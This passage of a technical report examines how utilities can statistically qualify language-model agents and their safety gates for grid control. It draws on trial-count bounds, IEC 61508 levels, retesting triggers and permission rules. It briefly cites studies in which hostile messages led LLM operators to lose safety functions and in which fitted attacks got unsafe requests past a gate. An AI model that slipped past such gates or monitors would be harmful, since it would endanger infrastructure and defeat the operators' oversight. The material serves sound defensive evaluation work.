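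Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users can upload a model to Mjölnir, run attacks against it, and compare its resistance with that of other models. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* mentions another project, STAISYS at Sandia National Laboratories, which will evaluate AI in simulated energy infrastructure.

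The July 2026 announcement of Stormbreaker gives no results, list of tasks or pass mark. The department seems to have left out a pass mark deliberately, because it wants users to explore a system's limits instead of relying on a single threshold. That is sensible for research, but a utility still has to decide what result is good enough.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

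(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,416 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Ten successes out of ten on PowerAgentBench-Dyn are compatible with an agent that fails a quarter of the time. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

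An agent that made six requests a day would need almost 14 years to reach 30,000. At the permission's maximum of 180 a day, it would need less than six months, but those requests would all come from one or two seasons.

Most of those requests would also be easy. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, 30,000 ordinary requests contain only about 30 unsafe ones. Stopping all 30 would show only that the gate misses fewer than about 10% of unsafe requests. Researchers therefore fill their tests with near-limit cases. The results then show how well the gate handles hard requests, and the operator has to measure separately how often they arise.

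### The bands in IEC 61508

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have worked with this problem for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that is needed no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that is needed more often or runs continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

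The software company itemis lists the bands below. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule to the upper edge of each band.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean demands required | Clean hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
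| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The first column means that SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands and SIL 4 at most one in 10,000, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors.

A gate that catches 95% of unsafe requests would fall short of SIL 1 if it handled 180 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 were unsafe. It would face an unsafe request about every six days, which is often enough that SIL 1's hourly limit applies, rather than the per-demand limit that its 1-in-20 failure rate would meet. It would approve an unsafe request about every 111 days, or 0.0004 an hour, which is roughly 40 times the hourly limit. Some of those approvals would cause only tiny breaches, but the gate clearly could not replace a protective relay.

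Even 30,000 trials without a failure wouldn't qualify a language-model agent for SIL 4, because the SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay contact that wears out. As itemis explains, nobody can give a meaningful probability for systematic faults, such as a mistake in the specification or the software. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system at each level.

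### Why 1,416 runs may count as 118

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. The Greek study by Mylonas and colleagues reports an approximate lower bound of 99.8% for compliance with its rules, based on 1,416 clean runs. Those runs covered only 118 tasks, each run three times on each of four models, and a task that doesn't trigger a fault on one run may be unlikely to trigger one on the next.

The formula that Kohli used for panels of models gives a rough correction. With 12 runs per task and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective number of trials is

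1,416 / (1 + 11 × ρ)

| Correlation between runs of a task | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,416 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 674 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 218 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 118 | 2.5% |

Nobody can estimate this correlation from runs that all succeeded, so the correct bound lies somewhere within the table's range. Xia's language-model tests have the same structure. His agents caused no violations on 174 unsafe requests under false data, and he gives an upper bound of 2.1%. But the requests came from 29 physical cases, and counting only the cases would raise the bound to about 10%.

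Repeating a test shows how consistent an agent is. But to estimate its failure rate across the feeder's conditions, an operator should use most of the test runs to cover different days, loads, sites and faults. For fixed code such as a tool whitelist, reviewing the code or proving it correct gives better evidence than either kind of testing.

Changing the model causes a different problem, because the new agent hasn't taken any of the old tests. Two models with similar overall scores can have very different weaknesses. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile messages led teams of language-model operators in a simulated nuclear control room to lose safety functions, and that the attacks that succeeded varied greatly from model to model.

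A failure rate measured in tests does not predict how often a system will fail against an attacker. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is reassuring if requests arrive more or less at random, but an attacker who finds the one request that gets through can send it repeatedly. Xia's gate approved nearly twice as many unsafe requests once the attack was fitted to it, so its failure rate depends on the attack as well as the gate. It is more useful to report what the attackers knew, what they could change, how long they tried and how far they got.

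### When to test again

A utility should decide in advance which changes make earlier results out of date. It rarely has to repeat everything.

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The language model, prompt or tool descriptions | The agent's tasks, its rate of unsafe proposals, and attacks on it |
| The gate's code, settings or margin | Conformance tests, then simulation with a hidden true state |
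| The feeder, such as a new factory or solar site | The network twin against fresh measurements |
| A meter, inverter or its firmware | Hardware in the loop, especially units and delays |
| The agent's permissions | Every stage, for the newly allowed actions |
| An unexplained breach, a near miss or a newly published attack | The test that should have caught it, and new cases based on it |

A hosted model can be updated without the utility's knowledge. PowerAgentBench-Dyn lists such updates among the things that can alter an agent's actions even when the task stays the same. A utility can ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed. It can also run the same 50 requests every night and investigate any change in the answers.

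If engineers adjust a gate until it passes 500 test cases, those cases show that the adjustments worked, but they are no longer a fair sample of what the gate will meet in use. The utility needs fresh cases for the final test, preferably from people who didn't build the gate. PowerAgentBench-SS supports this with a "sealed" mode, in which a separate host keeps the test cases and answers hidden, but the public version doesn't hide them.

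### What should justify wider permissions

Suppose the solar agent has been preparing releases for an operator to send, and the utility is considering letting it carry out releases itself when the predicted voltage is below 1.03. The evidence should come from releases in that range, including some on sunny afternoons. Success below 1.03 would not justify later raising the limit to 1.045.

Three hundred releases without a breach, on different days and with independent meter readings, would be evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That limit is still far above 1 in 10,000, so the utility must be able to tolerate a few failures in the first live stage. Releasing one site at a time with a wide margin meets this condition, because the voltage would usually stay below 1.05 even if a prediction failed.

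An operator can detect a risk of breaches earlier by measuring prediction errors than by counting breaches. If the errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.0008 from Xia's simulation, the actual voltage would exceed 1.05 in about 1 in 160 requests with a predicted voltage of exactly 1.048. Reducing this to 1 in 10,000 would require a margin of about 0.003 instead of 0.002. An operator can estimate the standard deviation from a few hundred releases without waiting for a breach, though rare large errors, such as those from a wrong phase label, won't follow the curve.

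The utility should also confirm that the controls work before relying on them. It could plant unsafe requests to test the gate and the reviewers, have a separate team attack the agent, and cut the agent's connection while several sites are at 80% to check that the fallback returns them to 60%. It makes sense to widen one condition at a time, such as the number of sites or the voltage threshold, so that engineers can tell which change caused a new problem.

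The utility needs to set the criteria in advance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 releases without a failure, which is the chance of error a 95% bound allows. If the utility restarts the count after every failure and widens the permission as soon as any run reaches 300, that agent will eventually pass. The utility should count every failure since the last real change to the system, and restart the count only after engineers have found and fixed the cause.

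The same plan should specify when to reduce the agent's permissions. A single breach after the gate predicted a safe result is enough to return the agent to preparing releases until someone can explain the breach. Prediction errors that grow over several weeks are also a reason to narrow the permission, even if the voltage has never exceeded its limit.
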